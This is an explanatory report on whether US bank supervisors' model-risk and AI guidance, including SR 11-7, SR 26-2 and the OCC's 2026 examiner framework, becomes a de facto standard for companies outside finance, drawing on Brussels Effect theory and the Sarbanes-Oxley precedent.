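# Do financial regulators' AI rules become the general standard for deploying AI?

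## What would make a financial rule a general standard?

Banks, insurers and securities firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, flag fraud, price policies and answer customers. Their regulators ask how they control these systems, including who approved a credit model, who other than its developers tested it, and what the firm does when its predictions are wrong. Most companies that use AI have no regulator that does this. A retailer that uses a similar model to decide who gets a discount must obey consumer and privacy law, but no examiner reviews its test records.

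One possibility is that financial rules become the general standard for deploying AI. The Federal Reserve and another US bank agency issued joint guidance on the risks of models as early as 2011, and the auditors, insurers and software suppliers that serve banks also serve other companies. Through them, what bank examiners expect could become what any careful company does, without legislation. Alternatively, these practices could stay inside the firms that financial regulators oversee, while other companies take their AI rules from elsewhere or do without.

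### How much force a financial rule has

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Supervision involves closer contact with banks than ordinary regulation does. Examiners go into the bank, read internal records and tell management what to fix, often in a written notice called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). An MRA is not a fine, and the weakness behind it may break no law. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) defends this practice because it is cheaper and safer to catch a deficient practice before it becomes a violation or an unsafe condition.

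The documents behind an examiner's demands differ in legal weight. A regulation is legally binding, and an agency can punish a bank that breaches it. Supervisory guidance describes what the agency generally regards as good practice and creates no legal obligation. The Federal Reserve committed in 2021 not to criticise a bank, or take enforcement action against it, merely for "violating" guidance. Its examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound conduct when they criticise something else, such as a practice that endangers the bank. So a bank that departs from guidance breaks no rule, but it may have to persuade an examiner that its approach is safe. No examiner enforces a voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

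The line between guidance and obligation has been disputed for years. A 2018 petition on behalf of financial institutions asked the agencies to confine MRAs to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices, and the agencies rejected that part. Two public-interest groups objected from the other side. One thought that even a rule stating that guidance is non-binding would signal to banks that they could ignore guidance.

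In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC moved partway towards the banks' position. According to *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, an "unsafe or unsound practice" is now one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that, if it continues, is likely to materially harm the bank's finances or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Practices that have already done such damage also count. The rule, which also sets a uniform standard for MRAs, took effect on 2 November. The OCC's announcement (2026) put material financial risks ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards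 through guidance.

This matters for AI because so much of controlling a model consists of policies, process and documentation. The main US text on the subject is even less binding. The three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The guidance does not strictly bind even banks, which weakens the case for expecting it to bind the rest of the economy.

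### Three tests

A de facto standard is a set of practices that most firms in a market follow even though no law requires them to. Here, a financial rule on AI counts as one only if it passes three tests.

One criterion is adoption by firms outside the regime. A logistics company documenting its models might be evidence that the practice has spread, but a bank doing so is not, because its supervisor asked it to.

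**Causation.** Firms outside finance follow the rule because of the financial regime. This is the hardest condition to establish, since two industries can arrive at the same practice separately. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes the same difficulty in judging whether the European Union's AI rules spread abroad. A country that passes a law like the EU's may have copied the EU or responded to the same need. Both laws may also draw on an earlier source. Many countries have privacy laws that resemble the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, but some scholars credit an earlier Council of Europe convention that had itself influenced the directive.

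To tell whether a financial rule has shaped how other companies use AI, it would help to know whether firms outside finance changed their practices after the rule, whether their policies repeat peculiarities of its text, and whether firms with bank customers changed first. None of these is conclusive alone. Interviewing a compliance officer about where a firm's policy came from may be more informative than all three.

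For a financial rule to become a general standard, companies outside finance would have to follow it in practice, not only on paper. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures because these confer legitimacy, then keep them separate from the daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. With AI, a company might set up a review committee that meets every quarter and approves what it sees, while the engineers release most of their models without its review.

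A privacy example shows how the same evidence can be strong on one test and weak on another. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites offered American visitors both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, two rights set out in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is good evidence of adoption and fair evidence of causation, though California had already passed its own privacy law, which weakens the causal evidence a little. It is almost no evidence of substance, because a site can offer an erasure form and still keep the data.

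### What can travel

"The rule spread" can mean at least five things, and they get more expensive as one goes down the list.

- **Vocabulary.** People outside finance start to talk about "model inventories" and "independent validation". This costs almost nothing.
- **Written policies.** The company adopts a document, frequently from a template.
- **Working controls.** Something in the workflow changes: an engineer cannot release a model until a person outside the team has tested it. Now the company pays in staff time and delay.
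- **Independent attestation.** An outside accountant or assessor gives a formal opinion that the controls exist or that they work.
- **Enforcement.** Somebody can impose a real loss on a firm that fails.

The tests apply to each item separately. In five years, companies everywhere could be using banks' vocabulary without having adopted their controls, and a survey that asks companies whether they "have an AI governance framework" would not show whether they had the controls.

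Other firms can copy a financial rule's text but not its official enforcement. The OCC and FDIC explicitly limited their August rule to institutions they supervise, and bank examiners do not oversee a retailer that copies a bank's policy. A private party can enforce the policy instead, for instance a customer who cancels the contract or an insurer who refuses the claim. Without such a party, the copied text may have very little effect. Siegmann and Anderljung give a sobering example from product liability law, where more than a dozen countries adopted rules modelled on the EU's 1985 directive, which had not produced much litigation in the EU itself.

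### The routes out of finance

There are six plausible ways for a practice to leave the regulated firms.

Contracts are the most direct way for a financial rule to become a general standard. A bank writes its obligations into its contract with a software supplier (lawyers call this "flow-down"), and the supplier may find it simplest to treat all its customers alike. Insurers can ask about AI controls before they write or price a policy. Auditors and consultants who learn a checklist at banks can use it with their other clients. Risk managers change jobs, sit on the same panels and study for the same certificates, so practices spread through the profession. Lawmakers who need a text quickly can copy an existing one, which turns a de facto standard into law. When somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may have to decide what reasonable care required. A published financial standard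 can serve as evidence of that even if it never applied to the defendant, and general counsel know this long before any judgment.

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in a 2000 collection), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argue that three pressures make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from parties that an organisation depends on for money or supplies. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, through shared training and shared ideas of good work. Contracts, insurance and the threat of a lawsuit are mostly coercive. Auditors and staff who move between industries spread professional norms, though an audit that a lender insists on is also coercive.

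DiMaggio and Powell's predictions depend on conditions such as reliance on a few sources of resources, ambiguous goals and technical uncertainty. Ambiguous goals and technical uncertainty are both common in AI deployment in 2026, so their theory implies that companies should be copying one another freely. Later empirical work has, on the whole, found stronger support for imitation than for the other two pressures. But this does not show that other companies will copy financial firms, because the theory does not identify whom an uncertain firm will copy. A manufacturer unsure how to govern its AI could look to a bank, but it could as easily look to a large technology company or its main competitor.

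*Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review of the research that followed, criticises studies that treat similarity between organisations as the cause of diffusion, when it is only one possible outcome. If two companies have near-identical AI policies, that is a reason to look for a way the policy could have spread between them, but it is not yet evidence that it did.

### Bradford's five conditions

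The best-developed theory of how a rule spreads beyond its legal reach is about territory, not industry. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the law professor Anu Bradford explained how EU rules come to govern business far outside the EU without treaties or threats. In the de facto effect, a company adjusts to a strict EU rule because it wants the European market, then finds it cheaper to work the same way everywhere. Sometimes the company later lobbies its own government for the same rule so that its domestic competitors bear the cost too, and a de jure effect follows. Bradford's later version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), gave five conditions for the effect. Some of them carry over better than others to a rule that covers one industry rather than one territory.

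The regulated market must account for a large share of a firm's sales. Bradford's example is an EU directive on scrapped cars. It had little effect on US carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, but it changed what Japanese and Korean carmakers did, because they had a strong presence there. Finance is a big buyer of software, so a supplier with many bank customers is in the same position as the Korean carmakers. An ordinary company that uses AI doesn't meet this condition, because it sells nothing to banks that a bank's supervisor would care about.

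The regulator needs expertise and the power to punish. Bank supervisors have an unusual amount of both, but only for the institutions they supervise.

One condition is that regulators prefer strict rules, because firms elsewhere already meet lax ones. Bank guidance is more demanding than the general law that applies to a retailer, so its content meets this condition. But its force has weakened in the US during 2026, for the reasons above. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a rule need only be stricter in some respect to spread, so parts of a financial regime could spread without the rest.

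*Targets that cannot move.* Bradford argues that US financial regulation is less likely to go global than EU consumer protection because capital can go elsewhere, while consumers stay where they are. She mentions the dispute over whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened corporate accountability after the Enron scandal, raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies off US stock exchanges. Her objection is somewhat weaker when a rule spreads between industries rather than countries, because a bank cannot become a retailer to escape its examiners. But an activity can move to a lightly supervised lender, and a firm can rearrange its systems so that fewer of them fall under the rule, which compliance people call scope reduction. I would call this condition half met, though it varies by rule.

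One condition is *non-divisibility*, meaning that the firm finds it better to follow one standard throughout than to run two. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said this condition "does the most analytical work". She distinguished several causes. Some are legal, as when companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some are technical, as when a service cannot easily separate one group of users' data from another's. Others are economic, because scale makes a single process cheaper.

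Whether a financial rule becomes a general standard for AI depends largely on which part of the system it governs. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes that a developer must make near the foundations of a system, for example in how it trains the underlying model. Keeping two versions is then expensive, so using one version for everyone becomes attractive. Rules about documentation, approval and monitoring govern a particular use of the system, and a firm can apply them to its credit model and skip them for its warehouse model without much trouble. Most of what regulators expect of banks is of this second type, so firms can fairly easily limit it to their financial systems.

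All five conditions depend on some firm operating both where a rule applies and where it doesn't. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast the EU's chemicals regulation, which spread because chemical companies operate worldwide, with its rules for metals, which did not because the metal industry is mostly regional. By the same reasoning, they thought the EU's requirements for AI credit scoring were unlikely to spread, since few companies provide credit checks in more than one country. But they thought a regional industry's rules could still spread if the industry relies on general-purpose models from a few multinational developers. If those models have to change to satisfy the rules, everyone else who uses them gets the change too. In finance, then, the firms most likely to spread a rule are suppliers and conglomerates.

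### The cost comparison

Siegmann and Anderljung treat non-divisibility as a comparison of profits. A company that has decided to stay in the regulated market has already paid the fixed cost of learning to comply. Extending compliance to the rest of its business adds the running cost of the extra controls and may reduce revenue if the compliant product is less attractive, while keeping two versions adds the cost of duplication. The company extends compliance when doing so is more profitable than keeping two versions.

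In an invented example, a company has 1,000 AI systems, 200 of which do regulated financial work and fall under a supervisor's rule. The company spends $2 million a year on keeping separate tools, training and records for the two groups and on deciding which group each system belongs to. Extending the rule's controls to the other 800 systems would end that expense.

Suppose the controls cost $5,000 per system per year. Extending them to 800 systems costs $4 million, twice what it saves, so the company keeps two regimes and the rule doesn't spread. At $2,000 per system, extending them costs $1.6 million, so the company saves $400,000 by treating all its systems alike, and the rule spreads to systems it wasn't written for. The break-even point is $2 million ÷ 800, or $2,500 per system.

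Benefits from outside the compliance budget shift that point. Write *N* for the number of systems outside the rule, *c* for the cost of controls on each, *D* for the cost of keeping two regimes and *B* for any outside benefits, less any losses from slower work. The company extends the controls when *N* × *c* is smaller than *D* + *B*. Some variations on the example:

| Case | Cost of extending | What the firm saves or gains | Outcome |
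|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per system | $4.0m | $2.0m | Contained |
| $2,000 per system | $1.6m | $2.0m | Spreads |
| $5,000, plus $0.6m off insurance and $1.6m profit on contracts won | $4.0m | $4.2m | Spreads |
| $2,000, but slower releases lose $0.5m | $1.6m | $1.5m | Contained |
| $2,000, after the firm cuts its in-scope systems to 50 and the cost of two regimes falls to $0.5m | $1.9m | $0.5m | Contained |

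People who expect financial rules to spread tend to overlook the last row. A firm's cheapest response to an expensive rule may be to shrink the part of its business that the rule covers, and each reduction also weakens the case for a single standard.

The 1,000 systems could also be a software company's installations, with 200 of them at banks that require the controls by contract. If the company extends the controls to all its customers, 800 firms that no financial supervisor oversees will receive them, perhaps without noticing. That would count as spread in the full sense, though the controls would cover only what the product does, not how customers use it.

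For a company with no financial business and no financial customers, *D* is zero because it has no second regime to save on. It also has not paid the fixed cost of learning the rules. At $2,000 for each of its 1,000 systems, it would spend $2 million a year, plus the cost of setting up. Only *B* can justify that expense, through a lower premium, a contract it would otherwise lose, or a better position in court. Most companies that use AI are in this group.

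## What do financial regulators ask of firms that use AI?

Whether a company outside finance would gain from copying banks depends on what bank supervisors ask for. As of December 2026, the relevant US documents are four current ones and a withdrawn one that shaped banks' habits for fifteen years. Few of them are binding.

| Document | Issuer and date | What it covers | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
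| SR 11-7 | Federal Reserve and OCC, April 2011; FDIC from 2017 | Quantitative models of all kinds | None; the agencies rescinded it in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13) | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, 17 April 2026 | Statistical models, and AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Guidance; departing from it does not in itself bring criticism |
| State examiners' guide | Conference of State Bank Supervisors, 16 September 2026 | AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbanks, generative AI included | An aid for examiners |
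| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | OCC, 4 November 2026 | Mainly generative and agentic AI | An aid for examiners; sets no expectations for banks |
| FS AI RMF | Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, February 2026 | AI across financial services | Voluntary |

Generative AI produces text, images or code. Agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record, with some freedom to decide how.

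### SR 11-7, step by step

SR 11-7 is one of the "supervision and regulation" (SR) letters that the Federal Reserve sends to the banks it supervises. It dealt with model risk, the chance that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because somebody misuses a sound one. Banks in the western states received it as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

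For this purpose, a model was any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to data and produces an estimate. The inputs could be a loan officer's judgments, as long as the output was a number. The definition covered credit scores, bond valuations and stress tests and, read strictly, many simple spreadsheets.

Suppose a bank wants to predict which small businesses will default on a loan within a year. Under SR 11-7, its developers would begin by writing down the model's purpose. They would justify the design, check that the data are accurate and relevant, and test the model, including to find the conditions in which it stops working. They would also document this work in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates and what its limits are. Because every model is somewhat wrong, the agencies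 expected the bank to allow for error, for instance by adding a cautious margin to the estimates or by using the model only alongside another.

People who did not build the model, will not use it and have no stake in its approval then validate it. The developers can do some of the testing, but an independent party has to review that work critically. Validation has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* Validators ask whether the design makes sense and whether evidence supports the choice of variables.
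- *Ongoing monitoring.* After release, the bank checks that staff use the model as intended and that changes in products, clients or markets have not made it obsolete.
- *Outcomes analysis.* Validators compare predictions with what happened. In back-testing, a common form of this, they use a period that the developers left out when they built the model.

Suppose the developers built the model using loans from 2019 to 2022, and the validators then run it on 10,000 loans from 2023. It predicts 300 defaults, but 460 businesses default. If the bank had decided beforehand to tolerate an error of up to 25%, the model has failed, because actual defaults are 53% above the forecast. The bank should then adjust the model, recalibrate it or build another. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because almost any error looks tolerable to a team that is already using the model.

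The guiding principle of SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, was "effective challenge", which means that objective and informed people criticise the model and the model changes as a result. The agencies thought this required incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the incentive, and a junior analyst who finds the flaw but cannot delay the release lacks the influence. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the 2011 guidance suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. Another company could adapt a validation template in an afternoon, but effective challenge is probably the hardest part of SR 11-7 to copy, because the company has to give somebody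 the authority to stop a profitable model and accept that they will sometimes use it.

Each bank also kept an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired across the whole bank, and reviewed each one at least once a year. Directors approved the bank's model policies annually, and internal audit checked whether the whole arrangement worked. Banks had to manage the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, and the inventory made this easier. For example, if ten models rely on the same house-price forecast, an error in that forecast will affect all ten.

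Models bought from vendors were not exempt. The bank was expected to obtain evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, validate the model independently, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. Vendors often regard evidence of how they developed a model as a trade secret.

SR 11-7 was never a regulation. However, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, the text did not mention this, and it repeatedly tied its provisions to "supervisory expectations". Banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it. The agencies first described it as non-binding in 2021, in a statement about anti-money-laundering systems.

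### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the outline of SR 11-7, covering development, validation, monitoring, inventory, vendors and effective challenge. But the agencies removed much of the detail that made SR 11-7 demanding. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

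The agencies have narrowed their definition of a model by adding the word "complex" and excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. For example, a program that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 is not a model under this definition.

The guidance is also aimed at fewer banks than before. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the OCC also treats institutions below that line as community banks. The 2011 guidance had no threshold, and the FDIC's 2017 version had one of $1 billion. The guidance may still apply to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business that community banks normally don't.

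The effort a large bank puts into managing a model now depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines its exposure (how much business depends on its output, measured for example by the size of a loan portfolio) with its purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement ranks higher than one that picks the recipients of a mailing. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes material. The 2011 text described materiality as important but gave banks no method for assessing it.

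The agencies no longer call for an annual review. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The agencies have cut a long discussion of validators' independence to a phrase about having enough of it "to maintain objectivity", and they consider a review's rigour more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. They no longer list directors' duties. They now accept that a bank may never see the code, data or method behind a vendor's product. For these products, they describe sound practice as understanding the model and checking its results, and they no longer mention contingency plans.

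It is debatable how much of this is a loss. A yearly review of a trivial model wastes skilled staff's time, and banks had complained about that for years. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually. But a fixed yearly date was easy for an examiner to check and for a company elsewhere to copy. A standard of "commensurate with risk" requires someone who can judge the risk competently, and a company without experienced validators may not have such a person.

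The agencies went further than in 2021 in making the guidance non-binding, because the guidance itself now includes their promise not to criticise non-compliance. Under a footnote, they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The August rule on such practices narrowed this power over banks supervised by the OCC and FDIC. A bank that never validates the model it uses for mailings therefore faces little risk of action. Examiners could still act if a bank let an unvalidated model guide half its lending, but they would have to base their case on the danger to the bank, not on the missing validation report.

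The agencies left out generative and agentic AI, which they said are new and change quickly. It isn't clear that SR 11-7 ever covered them. A language model that drafts a letter to a customer produces no quantitative estimate, though one that grades loan applications from 1 to 10 arguably does. The exclusion settles that question, but the technology is still supervised, since the agencies tell banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls. The agencies also promised a request for information (a formal call for comments that can precede new guidance) on how banks use AI. The OCC said in April that it would come "in the near future", and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis from July, still described it as planned.

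### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin covers ordinary AI. Its title comes from an executive order of that autumn under which some federal agencies use "super intelligence" for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The agency prepared the text with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

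The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column is based on the bulletin and on *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A record of what the system may and may not do, who can start it, and which data and systems it can reach |
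| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An assessment of each use before launch and after a material change |
| Control | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; cybersecurity; data governance; legal compliance; privacy; model risk management | Limits on an agent's permissions; rules for the data that prompts, outputs and logs create |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls again; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named owner for each use, a complete inventory, and monitoring that catches rare but serious failures |
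| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity again | A tested way to suspend the system and carry on without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the controls still work |

With a human *in* the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts while a person watches and has both the authority and a practical means to intervene. A person can hardly approve every transaction when an agent handles thousands an hour. The bank then has to ask whether the person on the loop could intervene in time, which is why the OCC treats volume and reversibility as relevant to the choice between the two.

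The most original part is the OCC's illustrative method for assigning AI uses to risk tiers. A use's tier depends on the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how much authority to act the bank has given the system) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication does not determine the tier, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. More consequential uses may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

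SR 26-2 would treat the same two systems differently. The drafting assistant falls outside the guidance because it is generative, and the simple agent probably does too if it only follows fixed rules, because then it isn't a model. The OCC's examiners, however, have a reason to spend most of their time on the agent. If any part of the US bank material is suitable for general use, the tiering idea is a good candidate, because a hospital or a warehouse can also ask what a system is able to do without a person's approval, even if it owns nothing that a bank would call a model.

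The OCC says the framework is not a set of requirements, and nearly every sentence about banks' conduct uses "may" or "could". Banks do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), a digest of the agency's announcements. They also do not need a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a formal statement of how much AI risk they will accept, although a board may adopt one under the governance component. Examiners should not treat AI as a risk category of its own and should scale their work to the bank's size and the importance of the particular use.

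The OCC's bulletin may still have some practical effect at national banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster repeats the OCC's disclaimer but tells clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. Banks that know what examiners may ask will tend to prepare answers, particularly when examiners return every year or so. The bulletin has no such effect at companies the OCC does not examine.

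### What examiners ask in practice

About 79% of US banks have a state charter, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A state agency supervises these banks together with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The four largest banks have national charters, and the OCC supervises them. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a guide that lists questions examiners may ask and documents they may request, and sets out tiers of risk. The guide covers generative AI, and PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) contrasts this with the federal model-risk guidance.

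The guide also has a wider audience than the federal texts. The group wrote it for examiners of state-licensed nonbank financial institutions as well as banks, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. These nonbanks include mortgage lenders and money transmitters, many of which have no federal bank examiner. This expansion doesn't count as adoption outside the regime, because these firms already answer to a financial regulator. By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described the states as moving AI into routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about documentation, risk and consumer protection.

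Federal agencies write common examination handbooks through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. Cain's *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, addressed to an accounting firm's clients, noted that the council had issued no booklet on AI and advised them to expect AI questions under existing examination headings. Much of the AI in a bank arrives inside other products, such as fraud monitoring or office software, and some banks may not think of themselves as using AI at all.

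Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that in autumn 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were asking banks whether they use technology developed in China, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control advanced AI systems that act with growing autonomy. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Little of this concerned back-testing. The report relied on six unnamed people, so its details deserve some caution, but the direction fits with the OCC's framework, which has components on resilience, suspension and agents' permissions that would have been out of place in SR 11-7.

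Examiners can ask such questions without any AI guidance because they have long supervised banks' security and ability to recover. Harker (2026) makes a similar case in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that although the federal agencies stopped short of AI rules, examiners already have tools for making sure that banks' systems operate safely. Sparse written guidance therefore doesn't necessarily mean sparse supervision. But this supervision may not spread, because examiners' conversations with banks are confidential and nobody else can copy them.

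Officials disagree about what regulators should do next, so the federal position of December 2026 may not last. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for a lighter touch on low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). In September, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, observed that they wanted the opposite of what the federal agencies had done all year, which was to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee then urged regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticise a bank (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

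### The industry's own framework

The most detailed US text, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), comes from outside the agencies. It adapts NIST's general framework for finance and contains 230 control objectives. Each objective describes a result, such as the firm being able to identify every AI system it relies on, and leaves the method to the firm.

Few small lenders could work through all 230 objectives, so a firm starts with a questionnaire on its stage of AI adoption, and the answers determine which objectives apply to it. A credit union with one purchased chatbot has far less to do than a bank that runs AI throughout its operations. Verapath's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup* explains that the package also includes a matrix of risks and controls and a guide to the evidence a firm should keep. Verapath says that firms which adopt the framework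 will be better prepared for examinations and can reuse the same evidence for several regulators. That is plausible, but Verapath sells compliance software and has an interest in the conclusion.

A companion document, the AI Lexicon, defines terms. According to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, a public-private partnership set up by the Treasury wrote it to give executives and managers in risk, compliance and technology a shared vocabulary. It is also meant for bank examiners, because some supervisors are still learning the subject. Meeting the control objectives takes far more staff time than adopting a shared vocabulary, and no authority requires even banks to meet them.

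### The same questions abroad

In a July analysis, CRA described international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The four most useful for comparison differ from the US texts in whom they cover, whether they include generative AI, and what happens to a firm that ignores them.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, issued its supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold, which are mostly the larger ones. Its five principles resemble SR 11-7, in that banks should identify and classify their models, govern them, develop them carefully, validate them independently, and compensate for their weaknesses. Its definition of a model is also nearly the same, but it covers qualitative as well as quantitative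 output, so a system that produces text can fall within it. The statement is not itself a rule, but the PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. British law allows regulators to hold senior managers personally accountable, and the US guidance has no equivalent arrangement.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its broader Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks, of any size, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Firms can scale their effort to the risk. The guideline does not have the force of law, but unlike the US agencies, OSFI has not promised that firms can depart from it without criticism.

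The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout its life, with board oversight. MAS started from the technology and worked towards its risks, whereas the US agencies' SR 26-2 started from an older category of model and left out generative AI and agents.

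The EU is the exception because it chose legislation that covers all industries. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they score individuals' credit, or assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers and users of such systems will have binding duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, with fines for breaches. Those duties did not yet apply in December 2026. Once they do, national financial supervisors will generally enforce them against the firms they already oversee, although the same rules also cover uses outside finance, such as employers' recruitment software.

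### How much of this binds a bank?

Very little of the US material is binding on banks, and most of what is binding is not about AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. That is difficult with an opaque model, so lenders have a strong practical reason to use a model whose decisions someone can explain. But the Act did not originate in bank supervision, and it already covers creditors in general, including retailers that lend to their customers.

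Banks follow non-binding guidance more closely than its legal status would suggest, because they need their examiners' good opinion for things like merger approval. Sullivan & Cromwell think the new guidance may also be read as endorsing the tailored model-risk programmes that banks already have. Large banks have spent fifteen years hiring validators and building model inventories, and they are unlikely to abandon all of that because the agencies withdrew SR 11-7. If practices spread from finance in the next few years, they may well be the ones banks adopted under SR 11-7 rather than the ones the agencies now recommend.

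None of these texts suits a company outside finance well. SR 11-7 is the clearest about who should do what and how often, but the agencies have rescinded it, and its definition of a model fits a chatbot badly. SR 26-2 is current but excludes the generative tools that such a company is most likely to have bought. The OCC's November framework covers those tools but, according to the agency, imposes no requirements on banks. A purchasing manager or a court looking for what US regulators *require* of a careful bank that uses generative AI would find general duties to operate safely and legally, and few, if any, specific ones.

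## Did Sarbanes-Oxley's internal controls spread beyond listed companies?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, was much more likely to spread than non-binding bank guidance on AI. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and the Act gave thousands of accountants and consultants experience they could sell to other clients.

The Act covers companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Most of these companies have publicly traded shares. The Act has applied to manufacturers and retailers from the start, and it applies to AI developers that list their shares. It does not cover private companies or charities, and Congress exempted small listed companies from its most expensive requirement.

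### What the Act requires

Sarbanes-Oxley requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports. An audit committee of directors who are independent of management must hire and oversee the outside auditor, and the company must disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert. The auditor may not sell bookkeeping, internal audit or several other services to a company it audits.

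Two provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley apply to all organisations, including charities, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's 2012 review of the Act's first ten years. One makes it a crime to retaliate against an employee who gives a federal officer truthful information about a federal offence. The other makes it a crime to destroy documents needed for an official proceeding. So a charity that wrote a whistleblower policy after 2002 had a new legal risk of its own and was not simply imitating big companies.

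Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are right. Under Section 404(a), management assesses these controls every year and publishes its conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the company's outside auditor also gives an opinion. According to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, controls cannot count as effective if they have a "material weakness". This is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts.

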